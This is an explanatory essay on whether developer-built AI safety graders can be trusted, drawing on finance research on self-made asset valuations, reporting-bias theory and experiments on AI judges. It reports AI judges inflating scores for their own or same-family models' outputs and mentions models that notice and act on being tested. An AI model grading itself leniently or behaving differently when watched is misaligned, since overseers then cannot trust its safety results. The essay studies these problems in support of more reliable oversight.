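# Trusting model-graded safety evaluations when the developer builds the grader: evidence from self-made valuations

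## Model-graded safety results and valuations without market prices

In a model-graded safety evaluation, one AI model, the grader, labels each of another AI model's responses as safe or unsafe. Developers of large language models run these evaluations before a release and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The company that trained the tested model often also picks the grader, writes its instructions and decides how to combine its labels into a percentage.

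Banks, insurers and investment funds do something similar when they report the value of an asset that nobody is trading, such as a loan to a private company or a stake in a start-up. Accounting rules call for the price the asset would fetch in a sale, so the firm's own staff estimate that price with a model and a set of assumptions. A higher estimate can benefit the firm by increasing its reported profits, its management fees or its capital above the regulator's minimum.

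AI developers that build their own safety graders and firms that value their own assets without market prices both gain from favourable results. Finance has the longer record, as research on AI graders is only a few years old. Researchers have measured how far firms' valuations lean in their own favour by using loan defaults, the values that different funds give the same bond on the same day, and rule changes with known dates. This evidence can show under which conditions self-made measurements have become inaccurate and which remedies worked, but not whether a particular safety score is right.

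### From a test prompt to a published rate

Developers use safety scores to make decisions about their models and to promote them to customers. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results inform decisions on whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it and what the next round of safety training should target. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch page for a model released that September, the company advertised the best results of any model to date on its own automated behavioural audit.

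Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes between code, model and human graders. Code can check whether a program passes its tests, quickly and the same way every time, but it fails on correct answers that take an unexpected form. Human experts give the most trusted verdicts but are slow and expensive. Models can handle open-ended text at scale, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human ones. Whether a reply about drug use helps someone come to harm is an open-ended question, and a large test may contain many thousands of such replies. Anthropic handles this by having its own models grade Claude's responses, "with human review as an additional check for accuracy", according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

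Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% (±0.73 points). This is the share of cases in which the model's response to a harmful request did not help with the harm. The company makes choices at every step in producing a figure like this.

The rate depends first on the prompts, which are harmful requests that Anthropic wrote or collected in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Harder requests would lower the rate, as would giving more weight to areas where the model is weak. Most of this model's shortfall against its predecessor came from one area, illegal substances.

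Next, the developer chooses which version of the product to test and collects its responses to the prompts. The 94.67% rate is for the model alone, as programmers access it through Anthropic's API. Anthropic also reported a rate of 99.53% with the standing instructions it adds on its consumer site. Those instructions reduced the share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, about elevenfold, without any change to the model.

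The grader consists of a model and a rubric, the written criteria the model applies. The developer chooses the model, which can be old or new, its own or a competitor's. It also chooses the rubric's wording, which determines how borderline cases are graded. In one test conversation, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative" and counted many replies of this type as failures, including ones that actively discouraged drug use. A rubric that passed them would have produced a higher rate of harmless responses from the same transcripts. In a separate test on covert influence campaigns, the company also lowered its own score by rewriting the criteria so that partial help towards a harmful goal counts as harmful.

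Many graders return a number instead of a yes or no, so somebody must set a pass threshold. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card for the successor model, Mythos 5.2, includes an example. To measure how often the model treats a situation as a test and acts on that belief, Anthropic had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. It reported that 43% scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said it chose 6 because, from that score upwards, the evidence ties the belief to a concrete choice the model made. Still, a threshold of 5 or 7 could have produced a different headline figure from the same transcripts.

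Before anyone relies on a grader, the developer compares its verdicts with human labels and edits the prompt until the two agree well enough. Anthropic's guide recommends close calibration with human labels and considers occasional human review sufficient once the system is robust. The developer decides whose labels count, which transcripts the humans see and what to do where they disagree. If the labelled sample holds mostly clear-cut cases, high agreement on it is little evidence that the grader judges the injection reply correctly. The guide also suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so the developer must decide whether an unknown counts as a pass, a failure or neither.

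Last, the developer turns verdicts into a rate and chooses which results to publish. A model's answers vary between runs, and the developer saves many intermediate versions during training. Anthropic reported results for the final version. It also noted that figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates", so a reader cannot safely compare rates from different cards.

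Models do even more of the testing in longer conversations. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts write a persona with goals and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user. The influence-campaign test has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, and each risk area has its own rubric. Policy experts then read transcripts from every area and describe what they find. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier card, the commentator thezvi listed among his concerns the growing automation of this process, with Claude evaluating Claude.

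Some of the published figures are unflattering. Fable 5.1 scored below all four earlier Claude models in the same comparison. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported a harmless rate slightly below that of the model it replaced. A company that wanted only good news could have dropped the measure. But a disappointing score can still be too high, and simple arithmetic shows how much a grader could shift it.

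Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 600 of them are truly unsafe, so the true harmless rate is 94%. Write *u* for the unsafe share, *m* for the grader's miss rate (the share of unsafe responses it passes) and *f* for its false alarm rate (the share of safe responses it flags). Then

reported unsafe share = *u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*f*.

With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the grader flags 540 unsafe responses and 47 safe ones, and the developer reports 94.13%. That is close to the truth, partly because the two errors nearly cancel. If a more lenient rubric raises the miss rate to 30%, the grader flags 467 responses and the reported rate becomes 95.33%. The score rises by 1.2 points even though the model has not changed. For comparison, the real gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor Opus 5 was 1.67 points.

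### Fair value and its three levels

In accounting, fair value is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale (not a fire sale) between market participants on the reporting date. Firms in the United States have applied this definition under SFAS 157 for financial years beginning after mid-November 2007, and IFRS 13 is the international counterpart. Both standards sort fair values into three levels according to their inputs (Filip, Hammami and colleagues, 2017, *Literature Review on the Effect of Implementation of IFRS 13*).

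Level 1 values are quoted prices for the identical item, such as the closing price of a listed share. Level 2 values are based on other market data, such as the yields of similar bonds when a firm values a bond that rarely trades. Level 3 values depend on unobservable inputs, which are assumptions the firm can't check against market data. An item can move between levels because they describe the inputs, not the type of asset. If trading falls so much that the firm has to replace market data with its own assumptions, the item moves to Level 3.

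Most fair values involve some estimation. In a sample of Fortune 500 companies that Filip and colleagues cite, quoted prices accounted for 23.5% of fair-value estimates for assets, Level 2 for 70% and Level 3 for 6.5%. Some investment funds, however, hold a large part of their assets in Level 3. The researcher Kolev called such values "marked-to-myth", a play on the accounting term "marked to market".

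A small example shows where the freedom lies. A fund owns a private company that should generate $10 million in cash next year. The fund's analysts assume that this cash flow will grow at a steady rate *g* for ever, and they discount future money at a rate *r* of 10% a year, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The value is the sum of all future cash flows after discounting:

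10/(1 + *r*) + 10(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + 10(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

As long as *g* is smaller than *r*, this endless sum comes to 10/(*r* − *g*).

| Assumed growth rate | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| 2% | $125.0 million |
| 3% | $142.9 million |
| 4% | $166.7 million |

Raising the growth rate from 3% to 4% adds almost 17% to the value. Nobody can look up the right rate. An analyst could defend any of the three with a plausible account of the company's prospects, and an auditor would struggle to prove any of them wrong. With growth at 3%, lowering the discount rate *r* from 10% to 9% also gives $166.7 million. Accounting researchers use the term "discretion" for this freedom to choose methods, inputs and sources within the rules. Discretion has a legitimate purpose, since the analysts may know things about the company that no formula contains. But it also lets a manager whose fee depends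 on the reported value choose 4%.

### Error, bias and drift

A result can be wrong even if nobody biased it. Random error scatters results around the right answer and is as likely to help whoever produced them as to hurt. Running the same model on the same prompts twice, for example, gives slightly different rates. More prompts and more runs reduce the scatter. A margin such as the 0.73 points in Anthropic's card shows roughly how large the scatter is, but not whether the rubric classifies responses correctly.

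A constant bias shifts every result in the same direction, whoever gains from it, and more data will not remove it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, for example, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grading code rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive software framework around the model, the score was 95%. The faulty grading had worked against the developer. If such a bias affects all models equally, their ranking is still correct even though their scores are wrong.

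Favourable drift is a systematic shift towards the result that benefits the maker. For example, a valuer has drifted if they assume 3% growth in ordinary quarters but 4% when the fund is raising money. Assuming 4% for every company, whether the client is a buyer or a seller, is a constant optimistic bias rather than drift.

A developer's results can be biased in its favor without any dishonesty. The CORE-Bench repair was justified, and Anthropic advises staff to read transcripts before taking any score at face value. But a team is more likely to investigate a strong model's score if it is 42% than if it is 95%. If the team looks for faults mainly after bad results, it will fix the errors that lower its scores and keep many of those that raise them, even if every fix is correct.

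Nobody can recognise drift from a single number. A rate of 95.33% looks the same whether the developer chose a lenient rubric because it matched their honest view of harm or because it gave the most flattering result of several they tried. To tell these apart, an investigator needs either an independent reference, such as a later sale price or expert labels that the developer did not select, or a change in what the maker stands to gain. If the errors change when the incentive changes, an innocent constant bias is a poor explanation.

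### Where the two settings match and where they part

| Model-graded safety evaluation | Level 3 valuation |
|---|---|
| Response or transcript | Asset |
| Whether the response is truly safe | Price in an orderly sale |
| Grader model | Valuation formula |
| Rubric wording and pass threshold | Unobservable inputs, such as the growth rate |
| Human labels for tuning the grader | Recent sales of similar assets for calibrating the formula |
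| Harmless rate in the system card | Fair value in the accounts |
| Release decision, reputation and sales | Profits, fees and capital requirements |
| Outside evaluator who regrades the transcripts | Auditor, or another holder of the same asset |

The biggest difference concerns the second row. Most assets are eventually sold, repaid or defaulted on, and researchers can then go back and score the earlier estimate. Many safety properties never get a comparable check. No future transaction will show whether the advice on safer injection was harmful. The nearest substitutes are expert judgement, on which experts may differ, and reports of real-world harm, which cover only a fraction of what a model writes.

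A developer also decides which prompts to include in the test, whereas a fund must value everything it holds.

A safety score, however, is far cheaper to check than a private company's valuation. Checking the valuation requires analysts and access to the company's books, while checking the score requires the saved transcripts, the rubric and another run of the grader. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software tool for stress-testing graders, describes automated graders as "orders of magnitude faster and cheaper" than even non-expert humans. Anyone with the transcripts can swap the grader model, change one sentence of the rubric or move the threshold, and see how much the headline score changes. Researchers in finance can rarely vary one assumption at a time on thousands of real valuations. But outsiders can rerun the grading only if the developer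 shares the transcripts, and a rerun measures how sensitive the score is to the developer's choices, not whether it is right. Graders have known weaknesses, including sensitivity to prompt wording and a bias toward long answers, and two graders that share a weakness can agree and both be wrong.

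## Theory of when a measurer with a stake shades the number

How far a firm shades a number in its own favour depends on what it gains from a better number and what it loses by exaggerating. In 2000 the accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled this trade-off, and theorists still build on their model. Nguyen (2015) derives it in a short set of lecture slides, *Reporting Bias*. The model is about a manager who reports earnings to the stock market, but the same steps apply to a fund that values a private company or a developer that publishes a safety score.

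### The reporting model

A manager learns the true value *v* of a firm and publishes a report *r* = *v* + *b*, where *b* is the bias the manager adds. Investors see only *r* and pay a price that rises by β for each extra unit of reported value, so β measures how much they rely on the report. The manager gains *x* for each unit of price, perhaps through a bonus or better career prospects. Bias also reduces the manager's payoff by *cb*²/2, which covers the work of justifying the number and the risk of getting caught. Because *b* is squared, a small exaggeration reduces the payoff very little, and each further increase reduces it by more than the last.

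One more unit of bias brings the manager *x*β through the higher price and adds *cb* to the cost. The manager stops where the two are equal:

*b* = *x*β/*c*

The true value *v* does not appear in this formula, so a manager with poor results inflates them by as much as one with excellent results. An unflattering report can therefore still be biased.

Investors can solve the same equation. Suppose that *x* and *c* are both 1, that investors know this, and that they rely fully on the report (β = 1). Every report is then 1 too high, so investors subtract 1 to get the true value. The manager fools nobody and still bears the cost of 1/2. An honest report would not help, because investors would subtract 1 from it too.

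The subtraction fails when investors don't know *x*. Say they believe that *x* averages 1 across managers, with a standard deviation of 2. Some managers care a great deal about a high price, and a few want a low one, for instance because they plan to buy shares. A high report may now come from a valuable firm or from an eager manager. Investors respond by relying on it less, and β settles at the share of the variation in reports that comes from true value:

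β = σ*ᵥ*² / (σ*ᵥ*² + (β/*c*)²σ*ₓ*²)

Here σ*ᵥ* is the standard deviation of true values and σ*ₓ* that of managers' stakes. With σ*ᵥ* = 1, σ*ₓ* = 2 and *c* = 1, the solution is β = 0.5. The average manager now adds 0.5, and investors take 0.5 off every report. A manager with *x* = 3 adds 1.5, and the firm's price ends up too high. If a firm with an average manager is worth 2 more than investors expected, its price rises by only 1. After reading the report, investors still have half of their original uncertainty (measured as variance), whereas they had none left when the stake was known.

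Managers as a group do better when investors are unsure of the stake. Their average net gain from the freedom to bias is β²(σ*ₓ*² − μ*ₓ*²)/2*c*, where μ*ₓ* is the average stake. This comes to +0.375 when investors are unsure of the stake and −0.5 when they know it. So managers would pay to have someone else do the measuring only when investors know their stake.

The expected bias is μ*ₓ*β/*c*, and most of the predictions that researchers test follow from it. The bias grows with the stake, so a fund should value its holdings more generously while it is raising money. It also grows with readers' reliance on the number, which is higher when they knew little beforehand and when they think the manager is well informed. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) adds that when investors learn about a firm elsewhere, such as from analysts or the press, they rely less on the manager's report, so the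 manager has less reason to bias it. The bias also grows when checking is harder, because *c* is then lower. Readers trust the report less in that case, which weakens the incentive to bias it, but the direct effect of a lower *c* is always stronger.

The model also predicts, less obviously, that drift increases when readers understand the motive better. In the example, the average bias was 1 with a known stake and 0.5 with an unknown one, but prices were correct only when the stake was known. The size of a bias is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. The model implies that if AI developers had to disclose exactly what they gain from a good safety score, scores could drift further while misleading readers less.

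All of this assumes that readers know the average stake, how much stakes vary, and how much a measurer loses by shading the number. Stock-market investors can learn these from thousands of reports and the results that follow. Readers of system cards have far fewer reports, and rarely a later outcome to compare them with. They know that a developer wants a high score, but not how many points this adds, so they cannot subtract even the average bias with confidence.

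### Observable inputs and the choice of level

IFRS 13 requires firms to use observable inputs rather than unobservable ones as far as possible. The usual reasoning is that a manager has less room to exaggerate when the inputs are public. *Trade-offs in the Design of Fair Value Standards* (Kronenberger, Kronenberger and Waldner, 2022) tests this reasoning in an extended version of Fischer and Verrecchia's model and finds that it often fails.

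In their example, a firm owns an apartment building. To value it, the firm can take the recent sale price of a similar building and adjust for differences in age or location, or it can use the average rent in the neighbourhood to project future income and discount it. The sale price and average rent are public, but only the manager has inside knowledge of how to adjust them. The accounting standard prescribes whichever method relies more on the public figure, and the manager faces a penalty for departing from that method's estimate.

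The expected bias again equals the stake times investors' reaction to the report, divided by the cost. The stake and the cost are the same under both methods, so only the reaction can differ. Investors already know the sale price and the rent, and they read the report for the manager's private knowledge. If that knowledge is precise under the prescribed method, investors react strongly to the report and the manager has much to gain by exaggerating. If it is poor, investors learn little from the report, so inflating it gains the manager little.

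Kronenberger and colleagues compared the current rule, which favours observable inputs, with an opposite rule that favours unobservable ones. The textbook trade-off, in which observable inputs give less bias but also less information, appeared in only a fraction of cases. In others, the current rule gave more information and more bias. When the building's value was very uncertain and oversight was moderate, the opposite rule gave both more information and less bias, and they found no case in which the current rule did both. Adding an auditor who is liable for errors reduced the bias, and higher liability reduced it further. Even so, the expected bias was larger for Level 2 assets than for Level 3 assets unless liability was extremely lenient.

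The result depends heavily on assuming the same cost of bias, *c*, for both methods. Most people who favour observable inputs do so because outsiders can catch an exaggeration more easily when they can look up the starting figure, which amounts to a higher *c*. Their argument is compatible with the model, in which public inputs reduce bias only if somebody uses them to check, and can increase it if they mainly make readers more trusting. Bias could increase in this way when a developer adopts a well-known public grader but still picks the prompts.

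Regulators could also let firms choose between Level 2 and Level 3. Mahieux (2024), in *Fair value accounting, illiquid assets, and financial stability*, shows that this can be the right policy for banks. In his model, a regulator sets capital requirements using reported values, and only Level 3 values incorporate the bank's private information. Given the choice, banks report at Level 3 only if their private information about an asset's quality is good.

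Rules that rely on Level 2 alone discipline a bank's managers well, but they tie every bank to the same public signals. One misleading signal can then force many banks to sell sound assets at once. Letting banks use private information reduces this dependence on shared signals but makes their accounts harder to compare. In *Essays in Financial Accounting and Auditing*, an earlier version of the work, Mahieux (2018) also considers banks that manipulate their private information, which makes Level 3 less attractive. His case for discretion thus rests on the danger of shared errors and does not require managers to be honest. AI graders raise a similar concern, because if every developer had to use one standard grader, its blind spots would affect every published score in the same direction.

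### The hidden model problem

Kronenberger and colleagues assume that the manager always applies the prescribed method. In practice, a firm can often choose among several acceptable methods, and that choice may matter more than any later adjustment. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) studies a bank that picks its own risk model. The regulator uses the model's output to set the bank's minimum capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A model that predicts fewer defaults lets the bank lend more with the same capital.

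Many models of loan losses are plausible, and the bank knows better than the regulator which one fits its loans. The bank can submit a more optimistic model than that one if it is willing to spend time convincing the supervisor and to risk making some bad decisions itself. The regulator sees the submitted model but not the one the bank believes in. Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem and contrasts it with model risk, in which the bank believes in a model that is wrong.

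In August 2007 Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, by its own models, should have occurred once in 10¹³⁵ years. The models were plainly wrong, but we can't tell from the losses alone whether anyone chose them because they were optimistic. Colliard predicts that banks which pick models strategically will choose more optimistic ones when demand for loans rises, when supervision is lax, or when capital requirements react more strongly to reported risk. The same theory predicts more optimistic models at banks with little capital, which fits evidence that such banks report lower risk for the same loans. If the errors are honest, none of these conditions should affect how optimistic the models are.

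A regulator can also penalise a bank whose losses were improbable under its own model. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, have done this for trading losses since 1996. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, and it must hold extra capital if its losses exceed that figure too often. Such penalties work well when rival models give different predictions for ordinary days. If the models differ only over extreme losses, the evidence of which one was wrong arrives after the bank has failed and can't pay the penalty. Safety graders could have the same problem. If two graders agree on almost every response and differ only on rare, severe failures, a long record without such failures would not show which one was too lenient.

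In Colliard's model, leverage ratios, which set a minimum level of capital regardless of measured risk, can backfire. They force the safest banks to lend less, which pushes up interest rates. Riskier banks above the minimum then earn more from each loan, so they choose even more optimistic risk models in order to lend more. If penalties are unavailable, Colliard finds it better to make capital requirements respond less strongly to reported risk. This is equivalent to a lower β in Fischer and Verrecchia's model and has the same drawback, which is that the regulator makes less use of what the bank knows. In a published version of the paper, Colliard adds audits of the risk models and warns that a national supervisor may knowingly tolerate biased models if it prefers lower capital requirements than international rules demand.

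It may seem obvious that a supervisor should ask to see every model a bank has built. Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, show why this can go wrong, using a bank that wants to make a $1 investment. The investment has four equally likely states:

| State | Expected profit for society | Expected gain for the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
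| 3 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 4 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The owners like state 2 because the bank's lenders would bear much of the loss. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that only separates state 1 from the rest. The regulator allows the investment whenever the models it sees imply a profit for society on average.

If the regulator sees everything, the detailed model leads it to approve only state 4, which is worth $0.15 to the owners. With the crude model, the regulator approves states 2 to 4, and the owners expect $0.185. So the bank builds only the crude model, and society's expected profit is $0.05. If the regulator instead promises not to look further, the bank builds both models, shows the crude one and uses the detailed one to avoid state 3. Society's expected profit doubles to $0.10, even though the bank is hiding the detailed model.

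Leitner and Yilmaz find that supervisors should sometimes limit their access to a bank's information. But full access is best when the bank gains so much from good information that it would produce it anyway, or so little that only very light supervision would encourage it to. An AI developer is probably in the first case if it needs accurate safety measurements to train its models. But if it builds extra graders mainly for publication, a duty to disclose every one could lead it to build fewer.

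### Choosing the lowest of ten readings

The managers in these models know the truth, or at least know it better than their readers, and prefer a different number. Drift can also occur when nobody knows which measurement is right. Suppose that 8% of an AI model's responses truly violate a safety policy. A developer tries ten graders that differ in underlying model or rubric wording. All ten are equally defensible, and each is right on average, though its errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer reports the lowest of the ten violation rates.

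If the graders' errors are independent and normally distributed, each reading is as likely to be above 8% as below it. The lowest of the ten is too high only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. On average, the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer therefore reports 4.9% on average, about 3.1 points too low. This happens even though every grader is unbiased and the developer could defend the chosen one in good faith.

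Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for people who compare options by estimated value and take the best-looking one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures, which translate into points here:

| Graders tried | Expected understatement, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
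| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few alternative graders. With this assumed spread, picking the most favorable of three graders would shift a score by about as much as the real gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor. A developer who revises a rubric several times over a few months and keeps the version with the best result has made the same selection, even without comparing the graders side by side.

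Choosing the lowest reading produces more error among graders than among AI models. If three versions of a model differ in how safe they truly are, the one with the lowest measured rate is often the safest, so part of its advantage is real. Smith and Winkler calculated how much this reduces the expected error, and their 2007 correction replaced figures that had overstated the reduction. With three options, the expected error falls from 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal to 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart. The original article gave 0.22 for the second case. Ten graders that score the same model all measure the same true rate, so the entire gap between the lowest reading and the average one is error.

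Real graders' errors are unlikely to be independent. The graders score the same transcripts, so an unusually easy set of prompts lowers all ten readings together, and many of them share training data or known weaknesses. If the errors of every pair of graders have the same correlation, ρ, each error can be split into a part common to all graders and a part specific to one grader, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. Choosing among graders can exploit only the specific part, because the common part shifts every reading equally. The expected understatement therefore becomes 1.54 × 2 × √(1 − ρ). *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to derive the correlated case from the independent one.

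| Correlation between graders' errors | Expected understatement with ten graders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points |
| 0.75 | 1.5 points |
| 0.9 | 1.0 points |
| 1 | 0 |

The effect shrinks slowly as the correlation rises, and about a third of it remains at a correlation of 0.9. High correlation also does not make the scores accurate. At 0.9, the shared error has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and only an outside reference such as human labels can reveal it.

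A developer can avoid the selection effect by choosing the grader before seeing any results, or by reporting the average of all ten. It is harder for readers to correct for the effect. Smith and Winkler propose blending the winning estimate with what one believed beforehand, which removes the bias if those beliefs are sound. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probabilities should come from. In the example, a reader could add back 3.1 points, but would first need to know how many graders the developer tried, how widely their readings varied and how strongly their errors were correlated.

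## Experiments on whether AI judges favour their own developer's models

A developer can get an inflated score even if nobody chose a lenient rubric. If the grader, which researchers usually call a judge, is the tested model itself or a closely related model, it may rate answers highly because they resemble its own. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge favours its own outputs, and family bias when it favours those of another model from the same developer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, describes a conflict of interest when a model family grades safety-filtered versions of itself.

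A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from that judge to detect bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of pairings, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus 5 first by a wide margin, so most of those verdicts were probably deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above a competitor's in only 18.8% of pairings, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower, so even this low rate may reflect some bias.

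### Gold judgments and human scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took that measure from three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Suppose that models A and B answer the same instruction and A picks the better answer. Let δ be the true quality gap in A's favour and *b* the extra credit A gives itself. The chance that A picks its own answer is then σ(δ + *b*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick A's answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, named after the difference between the biased and the gold judge, is the average of

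σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)

over all instructions. In practice it is the share of comparisons that A awards to itself minus the share that the outside models award to it.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 2.2 points less than the 54.5% that the outside models gave it. It therefore underrated itself, though it would seem biased in its own favour if its figure were compared only with the 50.0% that the Llama model gave it.

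The largest biases came from small or unfinished models. On 500 general requests from AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B's bias towards its own answers was 25.6 points before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 0.2 points after. Among Qwen2.5 assistants paired with a large Llama model, the bias was 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion. A bias as small as 2 points may be noise. If two unbiased judges disagreed on a fifth of 500 comparisons, the win rates they produced would still differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. The gold judgments are also imperfect, matching human annotators on only 74 of 100 sampled comparisons.

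Human scores avoid the reliance on other models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained annotators score each one on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. A regression split each judge's score into parts:

judge's score = *a* + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a relative) + error

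Here *a* accounts for how strict the judge is and which quality it is scoring, and β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. Self-preference is γ and family bias is λ. For instance, if humans score two answers at 0.5, a judge with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25 would give 0.40 to the one from another model and 0.65 to its own.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ, whereas Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had a γ near zero. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, at around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, but they were about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

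This design treats the annotators' judgments as correct. If judges rate some feature of their own writing more highly than people do, γ will include that difference, even if it has nothing to do with authorship. Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out potentially harmful requests, so the annotators never saw the cases that matter most for safety grading.

### Failed tests that a program can check

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used two benchmarks whose answers a program can verify, so no person or model had to supply the reference. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with hidden tests. Twelve judges decided whether an output met each requirement. They were GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models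 and three Gemma 3 models.

Pombal and colleagues looked only at requirements that an output had truly failed and measured how often the judge passed them anyway, which corresponds to a safety grader's miss rate. They divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is overall.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two by more than chance could explain. On LiveCodeBench, eight were clearly above 1. The ratio there was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because even if GPT-5 passed all of its own failures, it must have passed fewer than 5% of the unrelated models' failures. It was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

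Models that program well may make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no bias.

A more ordinary explanation than a model's preference for its own style is that it misreads a problem, writes a faulty program, and then misreads the problem in the same way as judge. The same could happen in a safety test, because a model that does not recognise why a reply is dangerous is more likely both to write it and to pass it.

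Most safety rubrics are less clear-cut than a unit test. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, is closer to them because its rubrics also cover matters such as tone and when to refer someone to emergency care. It has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. Five of the twelve judges, including GPT-oss-120B and Llama 4 Maverick, gave themselves lower scores than the reference did.

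Self-preference was stronger on communication, emergency referrals, and negative rubric items, which deduct points for things the response should not have done. It was weaker on following instructions. Safety rubrics consist largely of things a response should not do, so results from coding or arithmetic could understate self-preference in safety grading.

### The same answer in front of different judges

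For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank given by the seven judges that had not written it and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the seven ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it third, the bias is 2 positions. Every judge ranks the same text, so how well a model writes does not affect its measured bias.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average out of a possible seven. The average ranks below are calculated from the published biases and win rates.

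| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Bias in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

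The biases are not fully comparable between judges. Opus 5 had little room to show a larger one, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. The Qwen results might reflect careless ranking rather than self-preference. Careless errors pull average ranks towards the middle, which raises any answer that belongs near the bottom, including the judge's own. Carelessness can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's bias, because the other judges ranked its answers close to the middle and it ranked them near the top.

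The size of the bias also depends on the measure. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 positions higher because it marked its competitors' answers down even more. Safety graders usually label one response at a time, so the absolute score matters more for them than the rank.

The bias persisted when the test was changed. Without the rubric, it was 1.26 positions on a subset of 100 questions. In simulated consultations with patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation the judges were given. There was no comparison with physicians, whose blinded review was still incomplete. If GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identifies clinical merits that seven other models miss, this design would count its more accurate grading as bias.

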